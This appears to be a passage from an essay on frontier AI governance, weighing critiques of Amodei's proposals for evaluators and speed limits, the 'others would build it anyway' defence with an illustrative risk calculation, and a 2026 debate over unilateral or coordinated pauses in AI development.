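Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which has already adopted the testing it wants governments to demand of its competitors. He thinks Amodei is sincere, which he does not say of Altman or Musk, but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at about $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that evaluators who work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and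 that evaluators who earn the same will probably depend on funders who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Karpf's argument about pay is his best, and Amodei's plan doesn't address it. Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments in his September essay to require evaluators at every frontier company. In November Amodei outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally.

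A speed limit would hold back the leading company, but it might also keep that company in the lead, since its rivals would have to slow down too. Amodei wrote in September that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant to reassure companies that fear losing ground, but Stoller could quote the same words as evidence for his case.

### "Others would build it anyway"

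Amodei justifies building AI by arguing that the size of the risk depends on who builds it and how. He says a careful company can develop safety methods that others copy, and can show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. He calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

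The argument is older than Anthropic, and people who worried about an AI race have twice added another competitor to it. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Five years later, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because they were unhappy with its direction, and founded Anthropic.

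A little arithmetic shows when the defence works. Let k be the chance of catastrophe if a careless company reaches the most dangerous AI first, and c the chance if a careful company does. Let s be the chance that the careful company wins if it takes part, and let a be the extra risk because its presence makes everyone hurry. Then:

risk if it stays = s × c + (1 − s) × k + a

risk if it stops = k

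Staying is safer only if a, the risk the company's presence adds, is less than s × (k − c). Suppose k is 20%, c is 10%, and s, the careful company's chance of winning, is 50%. Then a must be below 5 percentage points. If the company's presence adds 3 points, staying lowers the total risk from 20% to 18%. If it adds 8 points, staying raises the risk to 23%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But an executive has strong reasons to overrate his own company's care and to underrate how much it speeds up the others. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The calculation also leaves out how others might react if the company stopped. If a leading developer closed its laboratory and said publicly why, governments might restrain the rest, which would lower k.

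Oil companies have used the same defence in court. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, and rejected the argument that competitors would replace its sales. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024, partly because Shell could comply by giving up some of its fuel trading, which other companies would take over with no benefit to the climate. So the defence is sometimes correct, depending on how easily others can replace the product. Another company's oil is just as good, but a competitor would need some time to replace the world's most capable AI model, and safety researchers could use that time.

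People who agree that AI might kill everyone argued about this defence throughout November 2026. They were responding to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but wants a fallback in case governments never agree to one. In the fallback, the companies that take safety seriously stay ahead of the rest, pause together on the brink of superintelligence, and use their lead for safety research. They then release their AI just before the others catch up. Alexander had doubted a similar plan in 2023 and still calls this one dangerous, but he argues that nobody will be left to carry it out if the careful companies have already quit.

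Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a worldwide pause may never come, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he puts the burden of proof on the people building something that might kill everyone. He thinks resignations obviously help to raise the alarm, and that every advance by a careful company leaves less time. He expects reasonable calls to stop would, on balance, help even the fallback plan.

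Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, makes the sharpest objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He says that Alexander's fallback is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that the bad guys don't get it first. Anyone can consider himself one of the good guys, and if a Chinese laboratory reasons the same way, both sides race. Alexander replied that he prefers a mutual pause and, failing that, a pause among the careful companies. In the part of his reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he acknowledges some risk that the careful companies would fail to agree on one.

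Amodei denies wanting to rush to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But it is hard to see how he can avoid rushing if he also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Newport and Amodei both write as if a company must either stop for good or carry on. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes a third course. A leading company would stop work on making its models more capable and move the staff doing that work to safety research and products. If its competitors didn't follow, it would start again. The company would risk part of its lead but not its existence, so it could no longer excuse itself by saying that others would carry on.

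OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 showed that a leading company can stop for a week or two and survive. But OpenAI was dealing with its own safety problems and did not make the pauses conditional on its competitors' actions, so nobody learned whether competitors would join a longer pause. Irving warns that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence, and a competitor's half-promise to slow down would be very ambiguous. A company could make the decision easier by announcing at the start how long it would wait for competitors and exactly what would count as joining.
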